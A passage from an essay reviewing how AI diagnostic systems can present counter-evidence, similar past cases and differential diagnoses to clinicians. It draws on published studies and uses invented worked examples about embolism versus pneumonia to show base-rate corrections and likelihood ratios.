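- Exclusion: an epileptic seizure is very unlikely, because the episodes have no clear triggers and the EEG shows no signs typical of epilepsy.

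Eight physicians from two German hospitals read ten real cases, gave their own diagnosis and explanation, and then rated three kinds of argument. They found attributions the most comprehensible and plausible. They rated exclusion arguments lower, even though excluding other diagnoses was the second most common pattern in their own explanations. Most would not have used any of them to explain a case to a colleague.

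In interviews afterwards, the physicians said they had no information about how reliable the predictions and explanations were. They also disliked getting the same kinds of argument for every case, however simple or ambiguous. The exclusion arguments may also have been too strong. Many people with epilepsy have a normal EEG between seizures. If half of them did, and 95% of patients without epilepsy did too, the likelihood ratio for a normal EEG would be about 0.53. A normal EEG would then roughly halve the odds of epilepsy, which is not nearly enough to rule it out.

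All of these arguments support the system's diagnosis, including the exclusions, which give evidence against alternative diagnoses. None gives evidence against the system's diagnosis itself, so the ratings don't show how physicians would judge such evidence. The study also couldn't have shown physicians correcting a wrong diagnosis, because none of them made one. They all chose the right diagnosis in eight cases, and in the other two the only exceptions were two participants who gave no answer.

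### Deliberate reflection

Much better evidence on contrary findings comes from experiments in which doctors have to find them without software. In deliberate reflection, a procedure developed by Silvia Mamede, Henk Schmidt and others, a doctor reads a case and gives a first diagnosis. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* (Kuhn, Mamede and colleagues, 2022) describes the remaining steps. The doctor lists the findings that support the diagnosis, those that oppose it, and those that should be present if it were right but are absent, then does the same for alternative diagnoses and ranks them all by likelihood.

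In an early experiment, Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte (*Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses*, 2008) had 42 internal medicine residents in Brazil diagnose 16 cases, some by pattern recognition and some by reflection. Reflection made no significant difference to accuracy overall. It improved accuracy in complex, unusual cases and left it unchanged in simple ones, where the first impression was presumably already right.

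Mamede and Schmidt (2017), in *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis*, reviewed 31 empirical studies, several of them their own, and found that reflection helped when people used it to check a diagnosis they had already made, especially if they were instructed to return to the evidence in the case. Listing all the features before forming a diagnosis did not help. Students who did that identified more features of wrong diagnoses, possibly because they had no hypothesis to guide them. A display that lists every finding could have the same effect.

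*Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) describes an experiment in which 186 students diagnosed four cases each. One group wrote down a first impression, and the other two went through the reflection steps with either two or six alternatives. The final diagnosis was right in 47% of cases with first impressions, 42% with two alternatives and 41% with six, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance. Students who reflected listed the right diagnosis in about 70% of cases, so they often thought of it without recognising it as the best answer.

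Lambe and colleagues suggest that students may already reason analytically when asked for a first impression, and that the cases, though hard, were not complex in structure. *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning*, a later review by Mamede and Schmidt (2022), concludes that the benefit depends on how difficult the problem is for the individual clinician, and that its value in real practice still needs research. In an easy case there is no error to correct, and in a case beyond the clinician's knowledge, the clinician may not recognise the findings that contradict the diagnosis. Clinicians may also not notice how much reflection helps them. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, reflection made students more accurate at diagnosing skin lesions but hardly changed their confidence, so their confidence matched their accuracy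 no better than before.

Reflection is also hard to turn into a habit. Kuhn and colleagues had general-practice residents study worked examples of the reflection procedure and explain it on video to an imaginary colleague. One to three weeks later, without a prompt to reflect, these residents diagnosed new cases no more accurately than a control group. Only 56 residents completed both sessions, so the study could have missed a small benefit. According to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, training in reasoning has generally had little or no effect on trainees' diagnoses, while teaching them which features distinguish similar diseases has looked more promising.

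This supports showing contrary findings on the screen. Software can prompt the clinician every time and supply the fact that yellow sputum distinguishes pneumonia from embolism. But the doctors in these experiments searched for objections themselves, and the search may account for some of the benefit. A clinician given a finished list could skim it.

### Losing a correct diagnosis

Almost every patient has some finding that doesn't fit the correct diagnosis, so counter-evidence can lead a clinician to abandon a correct diagnosis. In the study by Lambe and colleagues, reflection turned a wrong first diagnosis into a right final one in 30 cases and a right one into a wrong one in 40. The difference could easily be due to chance, so reflection may not do net harm, but changes from right to wrong were clearly not rare.

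Showing contrary findings is most dangerous when the system is usually right. A system that is right seven times in eight, as CORA was in the dermatology study, makes 100 wrong suggestions in every 800. If contrary findings lead clinicians to reject 20% of the 100 wrong suggestions and 5% of the 700 right ones, clinicians avoid 20 errors and make 35 new ones. To break even, the findings would have to make clinicians seven times as likely to reject a wrong suggestion as a right one. The ratio needed is much lower for the invented embolism alert, where most flags are false, although rejecting a correct flag also does more harm.

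This is a strong objection to showing contrary findings without their weights. The students had no figures for how much each finding should count, and neither does a clinician who reads "yellow sputum: atypical for embolism". With the weights and the prior odds, the clinician would see that the chance of embolism is still 12% and that the patient needs a scan. Often the right response to counter-evidence is to order a test before treating, which does much less harm than rejecting a correct diagnosis.

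### Objections on demand

When asked, a language model can produce objections to any diagnosis, including a correct one. The mere existence of an objection is therefore not evidence against the diagnosis, just as the existence of a heat map is not evidence for it.

An objection to a diagnosis can be true but uninformative. Textbooks list coughing up blood as a sign of embolism, so a model might count its absence as evidence against embolism in a breathless patient. If 5% of patients with a clot and 4% of those without one cough up blood, the absence of this sign has a likelihood ratio of 0.99, so a clinician who confirms it in the record still learns practically nothing. "No known clotting disorder" is similarly uninformative when nobody has tested for one.

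Developers can measure how informative the objections are by running the model on past patients whose diagnoses are known. Suppose clinicians find at least one objection convincing for 80% of the wrong diagnoses and 60% of the right ones. If the system is right 87.5% of the time, a convincing objection lowers the chance that its diagnosis is right only to 84%. Most clinicians would probably lose more confidence than that.

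A safer arrangement would limit the language model to finding contrary facts in the record, linking to where each one appears, and labelling anything nobody checked. The weight given to each fact would come from patient data, and the model would be allowed to return nothing. It should also examine the rival diagnoses in the same way. The invented patient may well have findings against pneumonia too, and a clinician who asks only for objections to embolism won't see them.

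## Similar past cases

Findings are hard to weigh one by one when they overlap, as fever and yellow sputum do. A clinician can instead compare the whole patient with earlier patients whose diagnoses are known and in whom such findings occurred in their natural combinations. But software can select those earlier patients in several ways, and the selection largely determines what the clinician can conclude.

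### Five comparisons

Take the invented patient from before, who has a recent operation, an earlier clot, yellow sputum and clear leg veins. The system suggests embolism and could show any of these past patients:

| Past patients shown | What the clinician can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The nearest, whatever their diagnosis | Roughly how often such patients have a clot, and what the others had | Whether the archive has the same mix of patients as the clinic |
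| The nearest with an embolism | What an embolism looked like in a similar patient | Whether pneumonia would fit just as well |
| The nearest with a different diagnosis | Which other disease can look like this, and which findings differ | How common that disease is |
| A typical embolism | Which usual features this patient lacks | How often a real embolism lacks them |
| An unusual embolism | That a patient can have an embolism without the usual features | How rarely this happens |

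Only the first comparison bears directly on how likely an embolism is. The second is supporting evidence and has the same weakness as a heat map. In a large archive, the software can find an embolism case that fairly closely resembles almost any breathless patient, including one with pneumonia.

Showing an unusual past case is useful when a clinician is about to reject a correct diagnosis because the patient doesn't match the textbook description. But it can also make a wrong diagnosis harder to reject, since almost any mismatch has occurred in some past case.

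The list that Schoonderwoerd and colleagues gave the paediatricians covered similar cases only if they had received the same diagnosis. The researchers later designed a screen without this restriction, which showed each similar case with its own diagnosis. This is an improvement, because a doctor can't find an alternative diagnosis among cases selected because their diagnosis matches the system's.

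### How retrieval works

Retrieval takes four steps. First, the software represents each patient as a list of numbers. For a medical record, these might be age, heart rate, oxygen level, and a 1 or 0 for whether the patient recently had an operation. For an image, a neural network usually computes the list, called an embedding, and images with similar features get similar numbers.

Second, developers choose a distance, which measures how far apart two lists are. A common choice is:

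distance = √(w₁(a₁ − b₁)² + w₂(a₂ − b₂)² + …)

Here a and b are the two patients' values for each feature, and w is the weight of that feature. The weights can change which patient is nearest. Suppose the current patient has a heart rate of 110 and an oxygen level of 90%. One past patient had a heart rate of 112 and an oxygen level of 97%, and another had 120 and 90%. With equal weights, the first past patient is nearer (a distance of 7.3 against 10), even though that patient's oxygen was normal. If developers first divide each difference by the amount the measurement typically varies, say 20 beats and 4 percentage points, the second is nearer (0.5 against 1.75).

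Third, the software ranks the archived patients by their distance from the new one. Fourth, it shows the closest patients with their confirmed outcomes, which for embolism come from a scan or later follow-up. If the archive stored the system's own past diagnoses instead, those patients' diagnoses would tend to match the new one whether or not the new one was right.

### Close in the numbers, different in the clinic

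*Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes a search tool from Google called SMILY (Similar Medical Images Like Yours). SMILY uses a neural network not built specifically for pathology to represent each tissue image as 128 numbers. When a pathologist submits an image, SMILY returns the past patients' images with the closest numbers, along with their diagnoses. Images with similar numbers do not necessarily share the features that matter for a diagnosis.

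Computer scientists call this mismatch the semantic gap. One pathologist who tried SMILY called a result a red herring because it resembled the patient's image in an unimportant way. The features that matter also change during a diagnosis. Another pathologist might care about inflammation at one point and want to ignore it at the next, so no fixed measure of similarity could suit both.

Medical records have the same problem. If 30 findings are weighted equally, clear leg veins count no more than any other finding, although they may be the best reason to doubt an embolism. Similarity can also increase for the wrong reason. *Cases are King* (Gates, Leake and Wilkerson) cites McSherry's point that a shared feature doesn't strengthen a prediction if the feature counts against it. A past embolism patient who, like the invented patient, had yellow sputum will look more similar, but yellow sputum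 is evidence against embolism.

If the similar cases are found using an embedding from the same network that suggested the diagnosis, they aren't an independent check on it. A network that can't tell the shadow of pneumonia from that of a clot will probably place the patient among past embolisms for the same reason it suggested embolism.

### Eleven of twenty neighbours

In the emergency department, only one in ten breathless patients has an embolism, but the developers filled half the archive with embolism patients to give the model enough examples to learn from. If the software finds the 20 past patients most similar to the invented one, and 11 of them had an embolism, the clinician would naturally conclude that the chance of an embolism is 55%, which is too high.

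The archive has 100 patients without an embolism for every 100 with one, and the department has 900. Each neighbour without an embolism therefore stands for nine patients in the department. The nine neighbours without an embolism stand for 81 patients and the 11 with one stand for 11, so the chance of an embolism is 11/(11 + 81), or about 12%.

The general formula uses odds:

corrected odds = odds among the neighbours × (odds in the clinic / odds in the archive)

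Here that is 11/9 × (1/9)/(1/1) = 0.136, which again gives 12%. The neighbours raise the chance of a clot by only two percentage points, from 10% for the average breathless patient.

Twenty neighbours are also too few for a precise estimate. A 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 20 runs from about 32% to 77%, which becomes 5% to 27% after the correction. The patient could be above or below the 10% alert threshold. Including more neighbours would narrow the interval, but the additional patients would be less similar.

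The correction assumes that the developers sampled patients for the archive by disease status alone, so that those with an embolism are typical of the department's embolism patients, and likewise for those without one. This could easily be false. Suppose the developers kept only patients who had a lung scan, because only those had a confirmed outcome. Doctors scan patients who look as if they might have a clot, so the archive would contain too many clot-free patients who resemble embolism patients.

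If clot-free patients like this one were twice as likely to get a scan as the average clot-free patient, each of the nine clot-free neighbours would stand for 4.5 patients instead of nine. The chance of an embolism would then be about 21%, assuming doctors scanned everyone who had a clot. Developers can make this adjustment only if they know how patients got into the archive.

A simpler solution is to search consecutive patients from the clinician's own department, if their outcomes are known. The diagnoses of the most similar patients would then need no correction. With the same invented figures, two or three of the 20 most similar patients would have had an embolism, so the clinician would be much less likely to overestimate the risk.

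### Letting clinicians decide what counts as similar

In the paediatric screen design, each feature has a vertical axis, and each patient is a line that crosses the axes at that patient's values. A thick blue line marks the current child. The system first shows the four most relevant features and sets a range on each axis. It hides any past case that falls outside any of the ranges. The doctor can widen or narrow the ranges, add features, and choose which diagnoses to include.

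This shows clinicians how similarity is defined, which a distance over 128 unnamed numbers can't do. But strict ranges exclude a child who falls just outside one range, even if that child matches on every other feature, while keeping a child at the far edge of all four.

SMILY offers three ways to change a search:

- By region: the pathologist crops the part of the image that matters, and SMILY searches for that part alone.
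- By example: the pathologist selects useful results, and SMILY averages their embeddings and searches around the average.
- By concept: the pathologist moves a slider for a feature such as fused glands, and SMILY returns images with more or less of it.

To build the sliders, two pathologists marked which concepts appeared in 100 images. For each concept, a simple classifier found the boundary between the embeddings of images with and without it. The direction at right angles to that boundary represents "more of this concept". Moving the slider shifts the embedding of the patient's image in that direction, and SMILY retrieves the images now closest to it. About 20 labelled images were enough to find nearly the same direction as with all the labels.

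The refinement tools produced results with more of the desired feature, as intended. Pathologists rated how much of the feature the images contained on a seven-point scale, without knowing which results came from a refined search. The average rating rose from 2.8 to 5.3 with cropping, from 2.8 to 4.6 with examples, and from 2.6 to 5.4 with sliders.

Cai and colleagues then asked 12 pathologists to assess six prostate images on which other pathologists had disagreed. Each participant used SMILY for three images and a conventional grid of ranked results for the other three. Their main task was to assign a Gleason grade, which describes how severe a prostate cancer looks and often determines the treatment.

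| Measure (seven-point scale) | SMILY | Conventional search |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images for diagnosis | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Effort | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Belief in the system's capability | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Willingness to keep using it | 5.6 | 2.7 |

All 12 pathologists preferred SMILY, and trust went up, but the tool had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy or confidence. Cai and colleagues describe this as greater trust "without a loss in diagnostic accuracy", which slightly overstates the evidence. With only 72 assessments, the study could have missed a moderate loss or gain in accuracy, and they say that detecting subtle differences would take a full clinical trial.

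When SMILY returned a diagnosis that the pathologists hadn't considered, several wondered whether they had missed something. They then cropped out the gland or other feature they thought had confused the search, and ran it again. If the surprising diagnosis disappeared, that feature had probably caused it. This is better than accepting or ignoring the surprising diagnosis, and it isn't possible with a fixed list of similar cases.

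The same tools can also falsely reassure pathologists. Pathologists said they felt more certain when each refinement brought up more images with the diagnosis they had in mind. But the search by example does not use the patient's own image once the pathologist has selected examples. A pathologist who suspects grade 3 and selects grade 3 images will tend to get more grade 3 images, even if the patient has grade 4.

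Cai and colleagues warn of this kind of confirmation bias, though they found no sign that it had made decisions worse. They suggest that software could point out searches the user hasn't tried, or alert the user when a refinement has strengthened a diagnosis they weren't focusing on. A simpler safeguard would be to keep the first, unrefined results on the screen.

### Examples of the suggested diagnosis

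Two radiology experiments tested whether past cases help physicians judge a suggested diagnosis, and both included wrong suggestions. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues showed 12 chest X-rays to each of 69 physicians, 25 of whom were radiologists. For three of the X-rays, the AI's diagnosis came with four images in which physicians had confirmed that diagnosis. Physicians were meant to accept the diagnosis only if the new X-ray resembled the four examples.

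The AI was right about two-thirds of the X-rays. The last column below, calculated from the other two, gives accuracy at that rate.

| Help shown | X-rays the AI got right | X-rays the AI got wrong | All X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| Diagnosis | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% | 55% |

The paper reports an overall accuracy of 70% with examples, but that figure covers only the X-rays the AI diagnosed correctly. Compared with showing the diagnosis alone, adding examples raised accuracy by about five percentage points on those X-rays and did not raise it on the others. The five-point gain could be due to chance, since each estimate has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

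Solomon and colleagues conclude that physicians rely on their own expertise when the AI is wrong. The data can't establish this, because the physicians never gave an answer before seeing the advice. Also, without help they were right only 24% of the time on the X-rays the AI got wrong, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could have changed.

The paper also reports that examples helped most when physicians were unsure. About 30% of low-confidence answers were right with examples, compared with 15% with the diagnosis alone. But physicians rated their confidence after seeing the diagnosis and any examples, so the low-confidence answers in the two conditions may come from different kinds of X-ray.

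The chest X-ray experiment by Prinster and colleagues compared a box around the suspicious region with a single typical image of the suggested diagnosis. Each physician saw six correct suggestions and two wrong ones. When the suggestion was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with typical images. When it was wrong, they were right 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with typical images, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

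The gap was widest for a rib fracture (64% with boxes, 46% with typical images) and a hiatus hernia (97% and 80%). For the fracture at least, the reason seems clear, since a typical image of another patient's fracture doesn't show where to look, as a box does. Physicians also spent about four seconds longer on the advice when it came with a typical image. They were slower to agree with it, but the extra time did not measurably help them reject wrong suggestions.

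Neither experiment fully tested the retrieval of similar cases. Solomon and colleagues selected images by diagnosis rather than by similarity to the patient's case, and Prinster and colleagues used typical images prepared by three radiologists. Both experiments showed only cases whose diagnosis matched the AI's. Clinicians in the strep-throat experiment did see examples with the opposite result, but the advice they received was never wrong.

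### When a resemblance misleads

An accurate past case can still mislead a clinician through availability bias, which means overestimating how likely a diagnosis is because it comes easily to mind. Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, found that second-year residents who diagnosed cases without deliberate analysis made errors consistent with this bias when the cases resembled earlier ones. According to the paper, as quoted in Health Imaging's *JAMA: Reflective reasoning hones diagnostic accuracy*, a single earlier case was enough to produce the effect.

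Reading about a disease, like seeing an earlier patient with it, can mislead doctors when a later case looks similar. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read the Wikipedia entry on one of two diseases and diagnosed eight cases six hours later. Their average score was 0.56 on cases that superficially resembled the disease they had read about and 0.70 on cases that resembled the other one.

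Availability bias doesn't always appear. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* used the method of Mamede and colleagues with 117 residents and found no significant bias. Reflection tended to counter the bias in the 2010 experiment, but it did not always correct the errors in a dengue fever study by Li and colleagues, described in *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias*.

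None of these experiments involved retrieval software, but a display of similar cases could plausibly have the same effect, because it shows the clinician a look-alike with a memorable diagnosis at the moment of decision. If the system showed only the nearest case from the invented archive, that case would be an embolism for more than half of patients like this one, although only 12% of these patients have one.

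Retrieval could also reduce availability bias. Doctors already compare patients with those they remember, and they probably remember a missed embolism better than a routine pneumonia. A representative archive isn't skewed toward memorable cases. In an editorial on the 2010 experiment, quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010), Pauker and Wong ask how to identify when a mental shortcut such as availability becomes a bias. For retrieved cases, that depends partly on whether the clinician sees a representative sample or one striking example.

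*Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (Sheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers on clinical interfaces and found that designers commonly compare a patient's data with a cohort's, in line with how clinicians already work. The format is therefore familiar, but that isn't evidence that it improves diagnoses.

### Do neighbours with other diagnoses help?

The obvious remedy is to also show the most similar patient with a different diagnosis. The pathologists who helped design SMILY wanted this, and looked for the most similar images across different diagnoses to guard against missing a diagnosis.

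The best support comes from *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, a training experiment with 91 residents in Brazil. Residents diagnosed cases of either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice, compared the alternative diagnoses and received feedback. A week later, the researchers showed them a misleading case and then tested them on cases that looked similar. According to PSNet, residents without the relevant training were twice as likely to give the misleading diagnosis.

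Knowing what separates similar diseases seems to protect doctors from being misled by a resemblance. But these residents made the comparisons themselves, received feedback, and had a week to absorb what they learned. Showing clinicians a second patient's case on the screen might help much less.

Users may also dislike seeing a contrasting case. Gates and colleagues asked 89 people, mostly with a background in science or technology, to rate predictions of whether a pub-goer was over the legal limit for driving. Some predictions came with only the most similar past case, while others also included the most similar case with the opposite result. Adding the opposite case lowered ratings for convincingness and trust by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

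Gates and colleagues treat the lower trust as a drawback of showing the opposite case, but about half of the predictions were wrong, so lower trust was reasonable. To judge the opposite case, we need to know whether it lowered trust more when the prediction was wrong than when it was right, and the reported comparisons don't show this. Participants also only rated the explanations, so the study can't show whether they would have rejected more wrong predictions.

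An earlier study by Doyle and colleagues, summarised by Gates and colleagues, included decisions on whether to admit or discharge patients with bronchiolitis, a lung infection. The nearest case with the opposite outcome made little difference overall, but participants found it useful when they thought the recommendation was wrong. A prudent clinician would need such a case most then, although people who already doubt a recommendation may simply welcome support for their doubt.

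For bronchiolitis, participants also preferred past cases closer to the borderline between the two decisions over the most similar case. This makes sense because a past decision to admit a child who was less ill than the present one supports admission more strongly than a decision to admit a child who was equally ill.

A contrasting pair of past cases, such as one embolism and one pneumonia, makes the two diseases look equally likely, whatever the real chances are, because the designer chose to show one of each. The pair can show how the diseases differ, but the clinician needs a separate figure for how likely each one is.

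For the invented patient, the screen could therefore show the corrected 12% first, then the most similar past patient with an embolism and the most similar one with pneumonia, with their differences highlighted. If the embolism patient had a clot in the leg veins and the pneumonia patient had yellow sputum but no clot there, the clinician would see at once which findings to check again.

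## Differential diagnoses

Showing a past case of embolism beside one of pneumonia covers only two of the diseases that can cause breathlessness. Clinicians usually start from a differential diagnosis, the set of conditions that could explain the patient's findings, and then try to exclude them. Many systems also list several possible diagnoses, but the list isn't always a differential.

### More than a ranked list

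Suppose the system gives the following chances for the main cause of the invented patient's breathlessness. The 12% for embolism is the earlier estimate, and the other chances are also invented.

| Possible cause | Chance | Result that would largely exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 50% | A chest CT scan with no sign of infection |
| Heart failure | 25% | A low blood level of BNP, a hormone that a strained heart releases |
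| Embolism | 12% | A CT scan that shows the lung's arteries open |
| Other causes | 13% | No single test |

A classifier usually only scores each diagnosis, sorts the diagnoses by score and shows the top few. If the screen had room for two, an embolism ranked third would be left out. A differential diagnosis includes embolism because missing it could kill the patient, and also lists what would rule it out.

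Embolism calls for a test even though pneumonia is four times as likely, because its 12% chance is above the 10% threshold.

Developers could instead sort the list by expected harm. Suppose that missing an embolism is nine times as bad as an unnecessary clot test, missing pneumonia is three times as bad, and missing heart failure is twice as bad. Multiplying each figure by the disease's probability gives an expected harm of 1.5 for pneumonia, 1.08 for embolism and 0.5 for heart failure, which would move embolism up to second place. But clinicians could easily mistake this order for a ranking by probability, so it seems safer to sort by probability and mark the conditions that are dangerous to miss.

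The line for other causes matters too, because many classifiers divide 100% among only the diagnoses they were built to recognise. Without that line, the same patient would be shown as having a 57% chance of pneumonia, 29% of heart failure and 14% of embolism, all higher than with the line, although nobody had learned anything new about the patient.

### Why this and not that

A clinician may want to know why the system ranked pneumonia first rather than embolism. A contrastive explanation answers this by comparing a "fact", here the system's choice, with a "foil", an alternative the user expected or finds plausible. In *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019) consider such explanations easier to use than a full list of influences because they name fewer factors.

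For the invented patient, the explanation might read: "Pneumonia rather than embolism, because the sputum is thick and yellow and the leg veins are clear." Both reasons are true, but the explanation leaves out the recent operation and the earlier clot because they favour embolism and so don't help to explain why pneumonia was preferred. Yet among similar patients who have either pneumonia or embolism, 12 in 62 (19%) have embolism.

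A contrastive explanation therefore supports the system's choice and gives no reason why the alternative it mentions might be right. Software could also answer the reverse question, "Why might it be embolism and not pneumonia?" That answer would have to include the operation and the earlier clot.

The alternative diagnosis chosen for comparison also matters. If the software compares pneumonia only with heart failure, the clinician learns nothing about embolism, and if the patient actually has a collapsed lung, the explanation compares two wrong diagnoses. Wang and colleagues want explanations to go beyond contrasts and help clinicians form and test their own hypotheses.

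### Matching explanations to errors

Wang and colleagues start from mistakes that clinicians are known to make and choose explanations that might prevent them. They took most of the remedies from advice by Lighthall and colleagues on decisions in intensive care, and adapted them into things software could display.

| Error | How it happens | What the software could show |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness bias | The patient resembles one disease, and the clinician doesn't check whether another fits better | Typical patients for each diagnosis, and how this patient differs from them |
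| Availability bias | A memorable disease seems more common than it is | How common each diagnosis is |
| Anchoring | An early value or impression skews later judgement | How each finding affects several diagnoses, and what would make the leading one less likely |
| Confirmation bias | The clinician looks for findings that fit and neglects competing explanations | The patient's findings before any diagnosis, and how common each diagnosis is |

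The proposal for reducing anchoring would suit the invented patient. A low oxygen level supports heart failure and embolism as well as pneumonia, so it does little to separate the three. Showing this on the screen could keep the clinician from mistaking the low level for good evidence of pneumonia.

The proposal to counter availability bias could backfire because it takes each diagnosis's frequency from the training data. With the invented archive, the screen would show embolism's frequency as 50% in a department where it is 10%. A clinician who already overestimated the risk of embolism would see a number that seemed to confirm it.

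To try out the framework, the researchers built a tool that estimated intensive-care patients' risk of various conditions from their vital signs over the first 24 hours. Fourteen clinicians from one hospital, with an average of 2.9 years' experience, each used it on one or two patients while thinking aloud. Most wanted to form their own differential before seeing the tool's predictions. They then used the predictions to look for alternatives. If the tool gave a disease a higher risk than they expected, they went back to the vital signs that might explain it and judged whether those made sense.

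Some clinicians also assumed that their main diagnosis was wrong and looked for another that would fit. One found it useful to ask how different findings would change the prediction. Nobody can change a patient's history, but the answers helped her rank her differential.

These clinicians were interested in prevalence, which the Dutch paediatricians had rated low, but they wanted it for patients with similar characteristics or symptoms. That is much more informative than an overall figure. For the invented patient, it means showing "12% of patients like this one have a clot" rather than "10% of breathless patients have a clot".

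Wang and colleagues did not measure diagnostic accuracy, so their sessions can't show whether the explanations prevented any of the four errors. They also left the effects of wrong predictions and explanations for later work. The framework is therefore best read as a list of hypotheses to test.

### Asking for a justification at every step

ASCODI, a system for neurologists whose patients have briefly lost consciousness, takes part in the whole diagnosis. Battefeld, Liedeker and colleagues, in *ASCODI*, describe how it works:

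1. The physician asks for information about the patient, such as symptoms, medical history or test results.
2. The physician adds possible diagnoses to a shared screen, sets how certain each one is, and drags the relevant findings to it.
3. The system compares the physician's ranking with its own and marks disagreements with green or red arrows. The physician can ask for its reasons.
4. The system suggests what to find out next, or a diagnosis that the physician has overlooked.
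5. When the physician submits a final diagnosis, the system warns if it seems unjustified, for instance because the physician never considered a viable alternative.

A diagnosis is justified only if it explains the findings well compared with the alternatives and the physician has collected enough of the information relevant to the diagnoses under consideration. The second condition matters because a diagnosis can fit all the findings collected so far while important information is still missing. For example, checking this condition might show a physician about to diagnose an epileptic seizure that a psychogenic seizure is still possible and that the patient's psychological history deserves a closer look.

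To choose the next question, ASCODI maximises mutual information, which is the amount by which the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis. For a disease with probability p and a test that is never wrong, the amount in bits is:

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For the invented patient, a perfect test for pneumonia would yield 1 bit of information, one for heart failure 0.81 bits and one for embolism 0.53 bits. A system that ranked tests by this measure alone would suggest the embolism test last, though embolism may be the most urgent of the three to exclude. A better measure would also count the harm of missing a disease. Battefeld and colleagues include severity in ASCODI, but in the part that simulates how physicians think.

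In the most ambitious part of the design, the researchers plan to simulate physicians with particular biases, record which questions they ask, and train a classifier to recognise the same patterns in real users. ASCODI could then suggest evidence against a diagnosis to a user who seems to be looking only for confirmation.

ASCODI was unfinished and untested when its developers described it. They expect a warning to make physicians reflect, because insisting on a decision after an explicit objection takes effort. But it takes the same effort whether the physician is right or wrong, so if ASCODI's own ranking is wrong, its warning could lead a physician to abandon a correct diagnosis.

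### Do lists make clinicians more accurate?

A list can help most obviously when the clinician hasn't thought of the right diagnosis. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) tested this in a randomised trial with computer-simulated patients, and general practitioners (GPs) who received early suggestions were more accurate. Suggestions plausibly work best early because a doctor's first hypotheses strongly influence the final diagnosis. The prototype in *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017) was therefore designed to support GPs' first impressions, and was built into a commercial record system.

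A language model can have a similar effect on beginners. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, and those without one did so in 32.4%. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model got it right and none of the others did. Students probably gain more than experienced physicians would, because they know fewer rare diseases. The trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from seeing several possibilities and how much came from being told the answer.

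However, students in Lambe and colleagues' reflection experiment often listed the right diagnosis without choosing it. A list of diagnoses alone would not have helped them choose, but probabilities for several diagnoses might have, as they did in the skin cancer experiment by Tschandl and colleagues.

Lists can also do harm in easy cases, because a clinician whose first idea is right may switch to a wrong alternative on the list. Battefeld and colleagues cite a study by Shimizu and colleagues in which checklists improved diagnoses in difficult cases but worsened them in simple ones.

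Physicians' impressions of a system may not reliably reflect the quality of its differential diagnoses. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 37 physicians scored and ranked analyses of clinical cases written by language models and other physicians. Models that did better on standard medical tests got higher ratings, but the ratings rose less and less as test results improved. The later gains may not have mattered for these cases, or physicians may have been unable to see them. In that case, physicians would also struggle to tell a system that rarely misses a diagnosis from one that misses many.

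### Lists that are too long

One objection to differentials is that each extra diagnosis can prompt another test. Suppose the software adds ten rare diseases to the invented patient's list, each with a probability of 0.5%, and the clinician tests for all of them. If each test has a specificity of 95% and the tests' errors are independent, a patient with none of these diseases has a 40% chance of at least one false positive. With a sensitivity of 90%, only about 8% of positive results would be correct.

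Some systems produce lists of this kind. *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid* (Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues, 2024) tested two OpenAI models, both now old, on 75 complex cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. GPT-3.5 listed 30 diagnoses per case on average, GPT-4 listed 15.5, and the physicians who originally discussed the cases listed 16.8. Despite its shorter lists, GPT-4 had the correct diagnosis among its first three in 42% of cases, compared with 24% for GPT-3.5, although that difference could be due to chance.

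Applying a separate testing threshold to each disease would be better than cutting the list after three or five entries, which removes dangerous diseases along with harmless ones. Embolism is worth testing for at a probability of 12%, but a mild condition that clears up by itself might not be, even at 30%. The display can keep diseases below their thresholds on the list, marked "no test needed at present", so the clinician can reconsider them if something changes.

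### Lists that omit the right diagnosis

The more serious objection is that a list can narrow the clinician's search to the diagnoses it contains, and an incomplete list may look thorough. According to *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models*, three older models tended to suggest clusters of diagnoses from the same body system, and these clusters were often unrelated to the final diagnosis. For example, bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia and bronchitis are all infections, so a list of these three would not remind a clinician to look for a clot.

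Asking the model again is only a partial check. When the researchers repeated their requests, many of the same diagnoses came back.

The line for other causes is a simple safeguard. Suppose the invented patient tests negative for pneumonia, heart failure and embolism. Suppose also that each negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 for the disease it tests for, and doesn't otherwise favour one cause over another.

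| Possible cause | Before the tests | After three negative tests | After the tests, if the list omits other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 50% | 23% | 57% |
| Heart failure | 25% | 12% | 29% |
| Embolism | 12% | 6% | 14% |
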